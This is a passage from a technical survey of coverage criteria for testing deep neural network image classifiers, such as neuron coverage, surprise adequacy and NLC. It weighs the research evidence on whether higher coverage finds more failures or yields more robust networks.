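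4. Add the image to the suite if it is close enough to an image with a known label, and repeat.

At the end, the tool compares the label of each new test with the label of the nearest original image. If the labels differ, the test counts as an adversarial example.

In the two-neuron network, suppose the first test is (−0.5, 0), which leaves both neurons off. To turn on the first neuron with an input of at least 0.1, the linear program includes the constraint x1 + x2 ≥ 0.1. The smallest sufficient change is 0.3 per pixel, which gives the test (−0.2, 0.3). The test (−0.2, −0.3) turns on the second neuron in the same way, and neuron coverage is complete. With k = 1.9, both new tests have a margin of 1.8. Because the solver keeps each change as small as possible, the new tests barely turn the neurons on and stay far from the failures near the right edge of the square.

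Even if a linear program has no solution, a different activation pattern in the earlier layers might still turn the neuron on.

In the experiments, concolic testing reached 97.6% neuron coverage on an MNIST network and 85.0% on a CIFAR-10 network. DeepXplore reached 81% to 83% on the MNIST network and 78% to 83% on the CIFAR-10 network, but it finished in seconds, whereas concolic testing had a 12-hour time limit. The table shows what share of the concolic tests were adversarial examples when no pixel could change by more than 0.3.

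| Criterion guiding the search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

The stricter sign-sign criterion produced the lowest share of adversarial examples on both networks, while a different criterion produced the highest share on each. The share also depends on how the search measures distance. Neuron coverage on MNIST produced 13.93% adversarial examples, but 0.53% when the search minimised the number of changed pixels.

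Sun, Huang and colleagues had more success with pairs of neurons, using similar linear programs on ten fully connected MNIST networks with three to five hidden layers. Sign-sign coverage was between 86.7% and 100%, and coverage for each of the other three criteria was at least 93.9%. Depending on the network and the criterion, between 2.4% and 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. For VGG-16, they replaced the linear program with a gradient search and the single neurons with groups of neurons. Between 10.5% and 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial examples.

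### Too easy or out of reach

Critics can argue that a coverage criterion is either so weak that almost any test suite satisfies it or so strict that none can. The two-neuron network illustrates the first problem, because the single test (0.5, 0) turns on both neurons and so gives full neuron coverage.

High neuron coverage is also easy to reach in larger networks. In an experiment by Usman and colleagues, 800 MNIST images reached 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, even when all of them showed the same digit. Pei and colleagues started from 35 images and needed less than a minute on a laptop to cover every neuron outside the fully connected layers in each of three ImageNet networks.

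Usman and colleagues also measured many criteria on standard test sets. The table shows two of their networks.

| Criterion | LeNet-5 (MNIST) | ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1% | 14.0% |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 59.1% | 71.2% |
| Boundary | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Strong activation | 1.2% | 6.5% |
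| Sign-sign | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Value-value | 15.2% | 99.6% |

ResNet20's neuron coverage on the same 10,000 images is 100% or 14%, depending only on the threshold. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Ma and colleagues measured 8.6% boundary coverage for their LeNet-5 on the same MNIST test images, about 15 times the figure in the table.

A low score can result from poor tests or from items that no test can cover. For example, suppose the margin of the two-neuron network with k = 2.5 feeds into another ReLU. The margin is positive everywhere in the square, so this ReLU is always on, and no two tests can switch it. Stable neurons make a network easier to verify, but they also make full sign-sign coverage impossible. Sun, Wu and colleagues note that deciding whether any test suite can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so a tester cannot easily find out which items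 to exclude.

Even when it is possible to cover an item, doing so may take too long. In an example by Berthier and colleagues, DeepConcolic was used to increase sign-sign coverage of a convolutional network that classifies small pictures of clothing. The linear programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints. After ten steps, which took up to 15 minutes with a fast solver, coverage was about 0.003%. At that rate, full coverage could take about ten months. The high scores on the ten MNIST networks are therefore a poor indication of what is feasible on larger networks.

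### Full coverage with a missed failure

The strictest of these criteria requires a test for every activation pattern. Sun, Huang and colleagues call it safety coverage. For most networks it is far out of reach, but the two-neuron network has only four patterns. With k = 1.9, four tests cover them all:

| Test | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | on | on | 0.9 |
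| (0, 1) | on | off | 0.9 |
| (0, −1) | off | on | 0.9 |
| (−1, 0) | off | off | 1.9 |

Every test passes, but the network misclassifies the input (1, 0), where the margin is −0.1. This input has the same activation pattern as (0.5, 0). Within that pattern the margin is 1.9 − 2·x1, which is negative when x1 exceeds 0.95.

K-multisection coverage, which is based on ranges, does better here. Suppose training inputs gave the first neuron outputs from 0 to 2, and we divide this range into 20 sections. Full coverage requires a test in the top section, where the neuron's output is at least 1.9, so the margin is zero or negative and the test fails. With ten sections, full coverage might not reveal a failure, because the test (0.9, 0.9) reaches the top section and passes with a margin of 0.1. A failure that occurs only when several neurons have moderate outputs at once could go undetected with any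 number of sections, because the criterion checks each neuron separately.

### What would turn coverage into a proof

The exact verification described earlier is one way to turn pattern coverage into a proof. It replaces each test with a linear program that finds the lowest margin for the whole pattern, and it shows that the list of patterns is complete. For k = 1.9, the first linear program finds the failure that the test (0.5, 0) missed.

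Concolic testing already solves linear programs with nearly the same constraints as a proof. It minimises the change to the image, which gives one new image, whereas a proof minimises the margin over all images with the pattern.

The other way is to keep the tests and add a limit on how fast the margin can change. In the two-neuron network, the margin changes by at most twice the largest pixel change. The earlier proof for k = 2.5 combined this limit with a grid of 49 points, but fewer tests can be enough. The test (0.5, 0) has a margin of 1.5, so the margin is also positive for every input whose pixels each differ from it by less than 0.75. Applying the same rule to the other three tests in the table proves the property for the whole square except two small areas near the corners (1, 1) and (1, −1). Two more passing tests, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, −0.9), prove it for those areas, so six tests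 are enough for the whole square.

The proof depends on the limit of 2, which comes from analyzing the network's weights and not from the tests. The proof also needs tests close enough together to leave no gaps. This is easy with two pixels but infeasible with 784, unless the limit is so small that a few tests are enough.

### Coverage as a measure of thoroughness

The researchers who proposed these criteria do not present them as proofs. Pei and colleagues state that DeepXplore cannot guarantee that a network has a given safety property. Ma and colleagues concede that higher coverage does not necessarily mean finding new defects, and add that the same is true of ordinary software. Sun, Wu and colleagues call coverage a proxy for confidence in a network's safety. Berthier and colleagues observe that tests are almost by definition not exhaustive, but that engineers of safety-critical systems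 rely on them even where formal verification is available.

This is a fair reply to the example with the missed failure. A test suite can also run every statement of an ordinary program and miss a bug, and programmers still find it useful to know which statements never ran. But an inactive neuron is less informative than an unexecuted statement, because nobody knows in advance what the neuron should do or whether any realistic image would activate it.

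The case for neuron-based criteria depends on whether test suites with higher coverage scores find more failures, which researchers have examined in correlation studies. The experiments with DeepXplore and DeepConcolic found many failures but give little evidence that higher coverage helps find them. Adding the coverage term to DeepXplore's search reduced the number of disagreements it found, and the strictest criterion in the DeepConcolic experiments produced the smallest share of adversarial examples.

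## Coverage criteria based on distributions and input features

Neuron coverage considers each neuron separately, and very different test suites can cover the same neurons. Some later criteria instead measure how a layer's outputs vary, or how far they are from the layer's outputs on the training images. Others don't depend on the network and specify the kinds of image a test suite should contain.

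### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, start from the idea that networks are more likely to fail on inputs unlike their training data. They record an input's activation trace, the list of outputs from a chosen set of neurons, often a single layer. The input's **surprise** measures how far this trace lies from those of the training images.

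The likelihood version places a small Gaussian curve on every training trace and averages the curves. This gives an estimate f of how densely training traces fill each region:

surprise(x) = −log f(trace of x)

An input with a rare trace has low density and therefore high surprise. For classifiers, the calculation uses only training images with the same predicted label as x.

The distance version first finds t, the training image with the nearest trace among those with the same predicted label as x. All distances are between traces:

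surprise(x) = (distance from x to t) / (distance from t to the nearest training image with another predicted label)

Take the two-neuron network with k = 1.9, and suppose it had only two training inputs. One is (0, 0), with trace (0, 0) and a positive margin. The other is (1, 0), with trace (1, 1) and a negative margin, so it gets the other label. Three tests then have these surprises:

| Test | Trace | Margin | Surprise |
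|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.9 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Surprise increases towards the boundary between the labels. The first test has a surprise of zero, even though its first pixel is black instead of grey, because both hidden neurons output zero for either image.

To turn surprise into coverage, the tester sets an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into equal buckets. The score is the share of buckets that at least one test reaches. With U = 2 and ten buckets, the three tests reach two buckets and score 20%, because the first bucket excludes zero. A high score requires both familiar and unusual inputs.

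Reducing a trace to one number loses information. The tests (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) turn on different neurons, but both have a surprise of 0.71, so the second adds no coverage.

### How well surprise works

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that networks misclassified surprising test images more often. They also added 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks to the 10,000 MNIST test images. Coverage rose from 29.5% to 62.0% with the likelihood version and from 46.0% to 72.3% with the distance version, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Part of each rise may come from having more tests.

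The results depend heavily on the chosen layer. The researchers measured how well surprise separates adversarial examples from ordinary images, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For one attack on MNIST, likelihood-based surprise scored 99.6% using a pooling layer but 38.0% using the last hidden layer. The coverage experiment used the last hidden layer, which may explain why examples from this attack raised likelihood coverage by only 0.1 points.

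The limit U is also a matter of judgement, because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being relevant. A traffic sign given to an animal classifier is one example. For the likelihood version, Kim, Feldt and Yoo set U by hand to 2,000 for MNIST, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for one driving network.

Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 MNIST networks with the same architecture. The score of likelihood-based surprise adequacy for detecting adversarial examples ranged from 88% to 96% across the networks. Realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast, were harder to detect. Distance-based surprise adequacy averaged 84% on these and 97% on adversarial examples.

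The distance version also compares every test with every training image. Weiss and colleagues found that using only a random third of the MNIST training images gave almost the same detection results. But ImageNet has more than a million training images, and one test suite took over 12 hours in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021).

### NeuraL Coverage (NLC)

Yuan, Pang and Wang object that earlier criteria mostly divide continuous outputs into discrete items and neglect how neurons vary together. They list eight requirements for a better criterion:

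1. It describes the continuous outputs of neurons precisely.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how a layer's outputs are distributed.
4. It takes account of crowded and sparse regions in that distribution.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. It consists of matrix operations, which run fast on GPUs.
7. It needs little computation to update when a new test arrives.
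8. It has no settings for the user to choose.

Their own criterion, NLC, uses covariance. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer with m neurons,

NLC(layer) = (1/m²) · (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all neurons i and j in the layer)

The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores. In the two-neuron network, the tests (1, 1) and (1, −1) have traces (2, 0) and (0, 2). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is −1, so the hidden layer's score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.

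Yuan and colleagues judge NLC to be the only criterion that meets all eight requirements. To test whether it reflects variety, they made test suites by adding random noise to copies of just 100 images. The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

| Test suite | NLC | k-multisection coverage, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real test images | 1.03 | 8.5% |
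| 10,000 noisy copies | 0.05 | 27.0% |
| 100,000 noisy copies | 0.47 | 28.4% |

NLC gave the real images the highest score for all three networks, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The older criterion gave the noisy copies more than three times the score of the real images.

A second experiment used each criterion to guide a search. The search repeatedly blurred, rotated, brightened or otherwise changed images, and kept a changed image if it raised the coverage score. It stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table shows how many of the kept images a ResNet-50 misclassified.

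| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 743 of 889 | 24 of 31 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

The ImageNet mistakes found with NLC also covered more classes than those found by random changes (732 compared with 595). However, some of the images may no longer be fair tests, because the algorithm, as printed, compares each changed image only with the one it came from. That image may itself be a changed copy, so changes can build up.

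### Is NLC a coverage criterion?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it is not. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had earlier proposed surprise coverage. They say that a coverage criterion needs three properties, none of which is among the eight requirements:

- **The score never falls as tests are added.** A new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised.
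- **The score does not depend on the order of the tests.**
- **The score has a known maximum.** Developers can then set a target and decide when to stop. To be useful as a target, the maximum must also be reachable.

The NLC formula lacks the first property. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. In the two-neuron network, adding the test (−1, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, −1) lowers the hidden layer's score from 1 to 0.67, even though (−1, 0) is the first test to turn both neurons off.

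Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they count new tests only if those tests raise the score. The score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of ±5 come first, the score rises to 25, and then to 62.5 when the other two arrive. If the tests with outputs of ±10 come first, the score is 100 and the other two don't count.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure this effect. Depending on the network, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Sorting the tests the same way each time would make the score reproducible, but adding tests could lower it again. If smaller outputs come first, adding the tests with outputs of ±5 still reduces the score from 100 to 62.5.

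NLC has no upper limit either. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the score as far as they can. But a developer cannot tell from a score of 6,000 whether testing is nearly finished or has barely begun.

The scale of the score is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the outputs of a ReLU layer by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every label unchanged, but makes the first layer's NLC 100 times as large. One layer can therefore dominate the sum. In the experiments by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total. They suggest reporting each layer's score separately.

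They also propose replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which better reflects how the neurons vary together. They concede that this would not solve the main problems. The determinant would also give a layer a score of zero if even one of its neurons had the same output on every test.

NLC cannot measure how complete a test suite is, because its score depends on the order of the tests and has no maximum. Two teams could run the same tests in different orders and report different scores, and neither would know how much was left to test. The last layer also dominates the score, but this is less serious because scoring each layer separately would solve it.

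These faults matter much less when NLC guides a search for new tests, because the search adds images one at a time anyway and can stop at a time limit. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues agree that NLC could be useful for this, and they do not object to the design of the search experiment. The dominance of the last layer may even help, because that layer produces the class scores, and images that spread those scores widely are perhaps more likely to change the label.

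They do object to the experiment with noisy copies, because it assumes that a more varied suite must have higher coverage. Noisy copies of a few images may still make the network behave in new ways. The experiment shows that NLC is higher for real variety than for repetition, which is useful, but it does not show that NLC measures completeness.

### Combinations of scenario features

A tester can also define coverage without looking inside the network. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) ask experts to list a vehicle's operating conditions, such as weather and road shape, and the possible values of each.

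Covering every combination is usually infeasible. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Cheng and colleagues therefore require tests to cover only the combinations of values within each set of k conditions, where k is small. For k = 2, there are 190 pairs of conditions with nine combinations each, or 1,710 combinations. Each image covers 190 of these, so a test suite that covers them all can be much smaller than 1,710 images.

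Experts can also give each value a weight, and the number of images required for a combination is the product of its values' weights. If rain has weight 3 and a curved road has weight 2, the suite needs six images of curved roads in rain. The score is the fraction of required images that the suite contains. Images beyond the number required for a combination do not count.

Cheng and colleagues tried this with six conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the vehicle's current lane, and whether there is a vehicle ahead or an oncoming vehicle (two separate conditions). These give 70 pairs of values, one of which is impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, their tool repeatedly chose the scenario that would cover the most new pairs and used a driving simulator to create an image of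 it. Six new images were enough to cover all 69 possible pairs.

But full coverage of pairs can still miss combinations of three conditions. Weather, road shape and the presence of a vehicle ahead have 12 combinations, so 11 images must miss at least one. If the network fails only on curved roads in rain with a vehicle ahead, a suite with full pair coverage might never reveal the failure.

The score also depends on what the experts put on the list. Time of day is not among the six conditions, so a suite could reach 100% without any images taken at night. The score does not distinguish drizzle from a downpour if both count as "rainy".

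### Features learned by a generative model

A tester can let a model learn the features from images instead of asking experts for them. A variational autoencoder, for example, has an encoder network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder network that turns such numbers back into an image. If it is trained on handwritten digits, one latent variable might represent stroke thickness.

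*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) divides the range of each latent variable into k sections of equal probability. Full coverage requires a test for every combination of sections. Eight variables with three sections each have 6,561 combinations.

Dola and colleagues developed this idea further in input distribution coverage. The method uses combinatorial interaction testing, which covers combinations of a few variables at a time, to avoid testing the full set of combinations, as *TEASMA* (2023) explains. It also removes latent variables that carry only noise and filters out test images unlike the training data, according to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Autoencoders can help with this filtering because a trained one assigns higher probability to images that resemble its training data, as *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural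 Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) explains.

The tester chooses the number of latent variables, but *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* notes that there is no control over which human-understandable features the model learns in training. Because the model learns the features, experts don't have to list them, but it may be hard to say what an uncovered combination looks like.

A missing feature is also harder to notice. If the training photographs contain no snow, nothing in training leads the autoencoder to learn a variable for it. The filter may then discard snowy test images as irrelevant, and a suite without snow could reach full coverage. An expert can add snow to the list without having photographs of it. Surprise coverage could count snowy images if their surprise is below U.

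### Checking the criteria against the three properties

A score with these three properties can be used as a target but may still be uninformative. For example, the number of tests in a suite, capped at 1,000, has all three properties.

| Criterion | Never falls as tests are added | Independent of order | Reachable maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage | Yes | Yes | Not always, because some items may be impossible to cover |
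| Surprise coverage | Yes | Yes | Depends on the choice of U |
| NLC formula | No | Yes | No |
| NLC, counting only increases | Only if new tests come last | No | No |
| Pairs of scenario features | Yes | Yes | Yes, if experts rule out the impossible pairs |
| Combinations of learned features | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the method removes the impossible combinations |

In some cases, no test suite can reach full surprise coverage. In the two-neuron example with two training inputs, no input has a surprise above 1.35. With U = 2 and ten buckets, the top three buckets stay empty, so the score cannot exceed 70%. Setting U to 1.2 would make full coverage possible, but inputs with a surprise above 1.2 would no longer count.

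Kim, Humbatova and colleagues say that no other criterion they examined shares this shortcoming of NLC. Cluster-based coverage, which Guo and colleagues list among the criteria without a clear upper limit, seems to be an exception. It starts a new cluster whenever a layer's outputs are further than a set threshold from all existing clusters, so the number of clusters can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and a single neuron outputs 0, 1 and 2 on three tests. The tests form two clusters in the order 0, 2, 1 but only one in the order 1, 0, 2.

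Scenario coverage meets all three requirements most easily because people define its items and can usually tell which are impossible. Its score is the same for every network tested on the same images, so retraining the network does not change what remains to be covered. For the same reason, testers cannot use the score to find the conditions in which a particular network is weak.

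## Whether higher coverage means a more robust network or a better test

A coverage score is worth raising only if it is related to failures. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, point out that coverage metrics assume a correlation with "test effectiveness", which can mean either producing adversarial examples or revealing errors. Researchers often run together three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

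- **Test suites with higher coverage find more failures.** Testing this takes many suites of the same size for the same network, and a count of the failures in each.
- **Searching for coverage produces better tests.** Testing this means running the same search with and without the coverage score, with the same time limit and the same permitted changes.
- **Retraining on tests that raise coverage makes a network more robust.** The right comparison is a network retrained on equally many failing tests that do not raise coverage.

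### Failures in suites of the same size

A larger test suite usually has both higher coverage and more failures. If a network misclassifies 5% of images, a random suite of 100 images contains about 5 failures and a suite of 1,000 about 50. Coverage and failures therefore rise together as the suite grows, even if coverage gives no information beyond the number of images. One criterion, the number of different patterns formed by the most active neurons in each layer, is almost a count of the images. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that it rose almost linearly with the number of images, and at nearly the same rate for adversarial and unaltered ones.

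In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every suite 100 images. They made 2,095 suites by running adversarial attacks on ordinary images. The attacks also tried to spread each layer's activity more evenly over its neurons, which raises neuron coverage. They then correlated neuron coverage with the attack's success rate in 64 settings, one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds.

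Of the 64 correlations, 23 were positive, 33 were negative and 8 had no value. Only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), and 1 was strongly negative. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm the detection of failures. Comparing the 2 strongly positive correlations with all 33 negative ones overstates the case for harm, because the 33 include weak correlations. The results are good evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to failures, but weak evidence that raising it is harmful.

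*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined the correlation between coverage and the number of faults for 210 combinations of network, criterion and suite size. Significant positive correlations were rare, and none of the seven criteria, which included both versions of surprise coverage, showed them consistently.

Surprise coverage did better in a 2024 experiment by a different Yan and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues summarise. The experiment kept the test suite the same size and varied the share of adversarial examples in it. Surprise coverage rose with that share, but coverage under criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Usman and colleagues did see boundary coverage, which is based on neuron outputs, rise in a similar experiment, so the result may depend on the attack or the network.

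### What counts as a failure

Most of these experiments use adversarial examples as the failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural images are very sparse there. A search for adversarial examples can therefore find failures almost anywhere, and the coverage it gains may not have helped it find them.

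This objection also limits the negative results, because a criterion might be useless for counting adversarial examples and still indicate mistakes on ordinary photographs. The limited evidence on natural mistakes gives neuron coverage little support. According to Guo and colleagues, the 2019 paper found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural images. They also cite a 2024 study by Wang and others in which surprise coverage indicated natural mistakes better than neuron-based criteria did.

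Some experiments assume that one test suite is better than another and check whether a criterion gives it a higher score, without counting failures. The experiments behind NLC made this assumption, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues questioned it. If it is wrong, a criterion can get credit for giving a higher score to a suite that isn't better.

The most favourable recent result comes from Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*. They considered developers who have no correct labels for their test images, so they used metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between outputs. For example, a digit and a slightly rotated copy should get the same label. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing which digit it is.

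Some coverage metrics did correlate with the rate of such violations, and Zhou and colleagues call these metrics useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is. They also found that the metrics were not robust. Guo and colleagues explain that the correlations varied with the size of the test set, the relation and the dataset. A developer with a new network would therefore have to check the correlation again before relying on it, which requires the failure counts that coverage was supposed to replace.

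There is little evidence that test suites with higher neuron coverage find more failures. There is somewhat more evidence for surprise coverage, though the results conflict.

### Searching for higher coverage

A criterion that is poor at ranking finished suites might still help a search find new tests. But in the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, adding a coverage term to the attacks lowered their average success rate from 65% of images to 53% when the term had a weight of 1, and to 35% at a weight of 100,000. Some of this fall is expected, because any second goal with enough weight will draw a search away from its first. An irrelevant term of the same weight would have been a useful control.

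The evidence that the images became less natural is stronger. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured image quality automatically in two ways, by how recognisable and varied the images were and by how closely they resembled the originals. Naturalness fell as coverage rose in 44 of 64 correlations. Ten of those 44 were strong, compared with only one strong correlation in the other direction.

Raising coverage also biased the network's predictions toward one digit. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 300 correctly classified MNIST images, 30 of each digit, and changed them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the changed images as 8s. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make images look more like an 8 to the network.

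Yan and colleagues compared two tools, DeepHunter and PGD (projected gradient descent), on eight networks. DeepHunter changes images at random, for example by blurring or rotating them, and uses coverage to decide which of the changed images to change again. PGD is an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and does not use coverage. The networks misclassified between 61.7% and 94.4% of DeepHunter's images and between 88.7% and 100% of PGD's, and PGD's largest pixel changes were much smaller.

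The pixel comparison is unfair to DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Moving a digit slightly to one side leaves it looking the same but may turn some pixels at its edges from black to white. The comparison is also weak evidence about coverage, because the tools also differ in their search method and in the changes they allow to an image. A more informative experiment limited how much coverage could change during a gradient attack. The attack still succeeded almost every time, so finding failures did not depend on reaching new coverage.

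In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a larger network, satellite images and a second gradient attack. The gradient attacks again found significantly more failures than DeepHunter. The researchers also tested two versions of DeepHunter, one that only changed pixel values, for instance by adjusting brightness or adding noise, and one that only blurred or moved the image. The two did about equally well, so the kind of change probably does not explain DeepHunter's disadvantage.

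*DeepHunter* (2018) reports a more positive result. It started with images that three versions of a network all classified correctly, generated tests using one version, and ran the other two on those tests. The results largely agreed with the known difference in quality between those two. Generated tests can evidently reveal differences that the original images do not, but this experiment does not establish that coverage made the tests useful.

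Few experiments compare the same search with and without coverage guidance. Two were described earlier, one with DeepXplore and one by Yuan and colleagues. In these, neuron coverage reduced the number of failures found, while NLC, which Yuan and colleagues proposed, increased it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the effect of coverage guidance on test generation has not been studied enough.

Such counts also depend on the original labels still being correct for the changed images. Guo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Riccio and others, which found that test generators often produce images that no longer match their labels. Some images from DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, were completely white but were still labeled with the steering angle of the original road scene, so a "wrong" answer on them is not a meaningful failure of the network.

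### Robustness and retraining

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied 100 networks. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then produced the other 75 by attacking each network in three ways and retraining it on each set of adversarial examples. They calculated 25 metrics, including eight for coverage and two for robustness. The robustness metrics were a Lipschitz constant for the whole network and the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an image can change before the network labels it differently.

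The study compared the metrics using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics put every pair of networks in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Neuron coverage had correlations between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. A correlation of −0.2 means that two metrics put about 60% of pairs in opposite orders. The only positive correlation between coverage and robustness was weak, and it was for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

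These figures come from running the same standard test set on every network, so they don't show whether a better test suite would have higher coverage. A network with many neurons that never switch on will have low neuron coverage on any suite. The Lipschitz constant usually gives too loose a bound to measure robustness well.

In the second part of the study, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on them improved robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k coverage, which had a negative correlation on CIFAR-10. They suggest that fixing a bug in a program changes only the faulty part, while retraining can in effect produce a new network.

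Yan and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data in ten steps of 250, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network after each step. None of their eleven measures of robustness improved steadily. Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because retraining is partly random and one unlucky run can break a trend. But the correlations, which allow for such runs, were also mostly weak.

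Retraining did help against the kind of change used to make the new examples. The table shows the accuracy of one of the networks, which reads house numbers in street photographs.

| Training | Unaltered images | DeepHunter's images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 79.4% | 0% |
| Retrained on coverage-guided examples | 94.3% | 84.5% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.7% | 74.1% | 50.6% |

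Each method improved accuracy on its own kind of test and did little or nothing for the other kind. Yang and colleagues found the same when they restricted DeepHunter to changing pixel values, as PGD does. The two tools therefore seem to find different weaknesses, which is a reason to use both, even though PGD finds more failures.

Yang and colleagues also tested the retraining claim directly by retraining networks on failing images that raised coverage and, separately, on failing images that did not. None of the eleven robustness measures differed significantly between the two, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no reason to choose failing images by their coverage.

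Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023) took a more direct approach in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* by rewarding coverage during training. Their coverage measure is highest when a neuron's outputs spread evenly over a fixed range. The table gives accuracy under two attacks, PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's (C&W).

| Images | Attack | Ordinary training | Training for coverage | Adversarial training with PGD |
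|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | PGD | 24% | 47% | 88% |
| House numbers | C&W | 27% | 35% | 90% |
| Fashion MNIST | PGD | 7% | 18% | 91% |
| Fashion MNIST | C&W | 9% | 9% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 13% | 28% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W | 14% | 14% | 74% |

Training for coverage roughly doubled accuracy under PGD, which is more than the "slight improvement" that Piat and colleagues describe. But the gain disappeared under C&W on two of the three datasets. Much of the gain may therefore come from making PGD less effective. The attack results also call for caution, because the adversarially trained Fashion MNIST network scored 91% under PGD but only 86% on unaltered images. A true worst-case attack could not raise accuracy, since leaving the image unchanged is always an option.

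Coverage may have some value as an additional training goal, but adversarial training is far more effective, and combining the two never beat adversarial training alone. When a network is retrained on generated tests, the evidence is that failing examples help against similar failures, whether or not they raise coverage.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues surveyed, 50 used a version of LeNet, a design from the 1990s, and transformers received comparatively little attention. The results may not carry over to current image models, but there is no basis for assuming that coverage works better on them.

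### The same dispute about ordinary programs

Two of these papers appeared at the same software engineering conference in 2020 and take different views of code coverage in ordinary software. Yan and colleagues describe the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, and ask whether neural networks have a similar one. Harel-Canada and colleagues consider their negative result consistent with doubts about code coverage, citing a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes.

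Test suite size also explains part of this disagreement. Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the ability to detect faults once they controlled for the number of tests. Developers who add tests to raise coverage may well find more bugs, but much of the benefit could come from the number of tests rather than the higher coverage.

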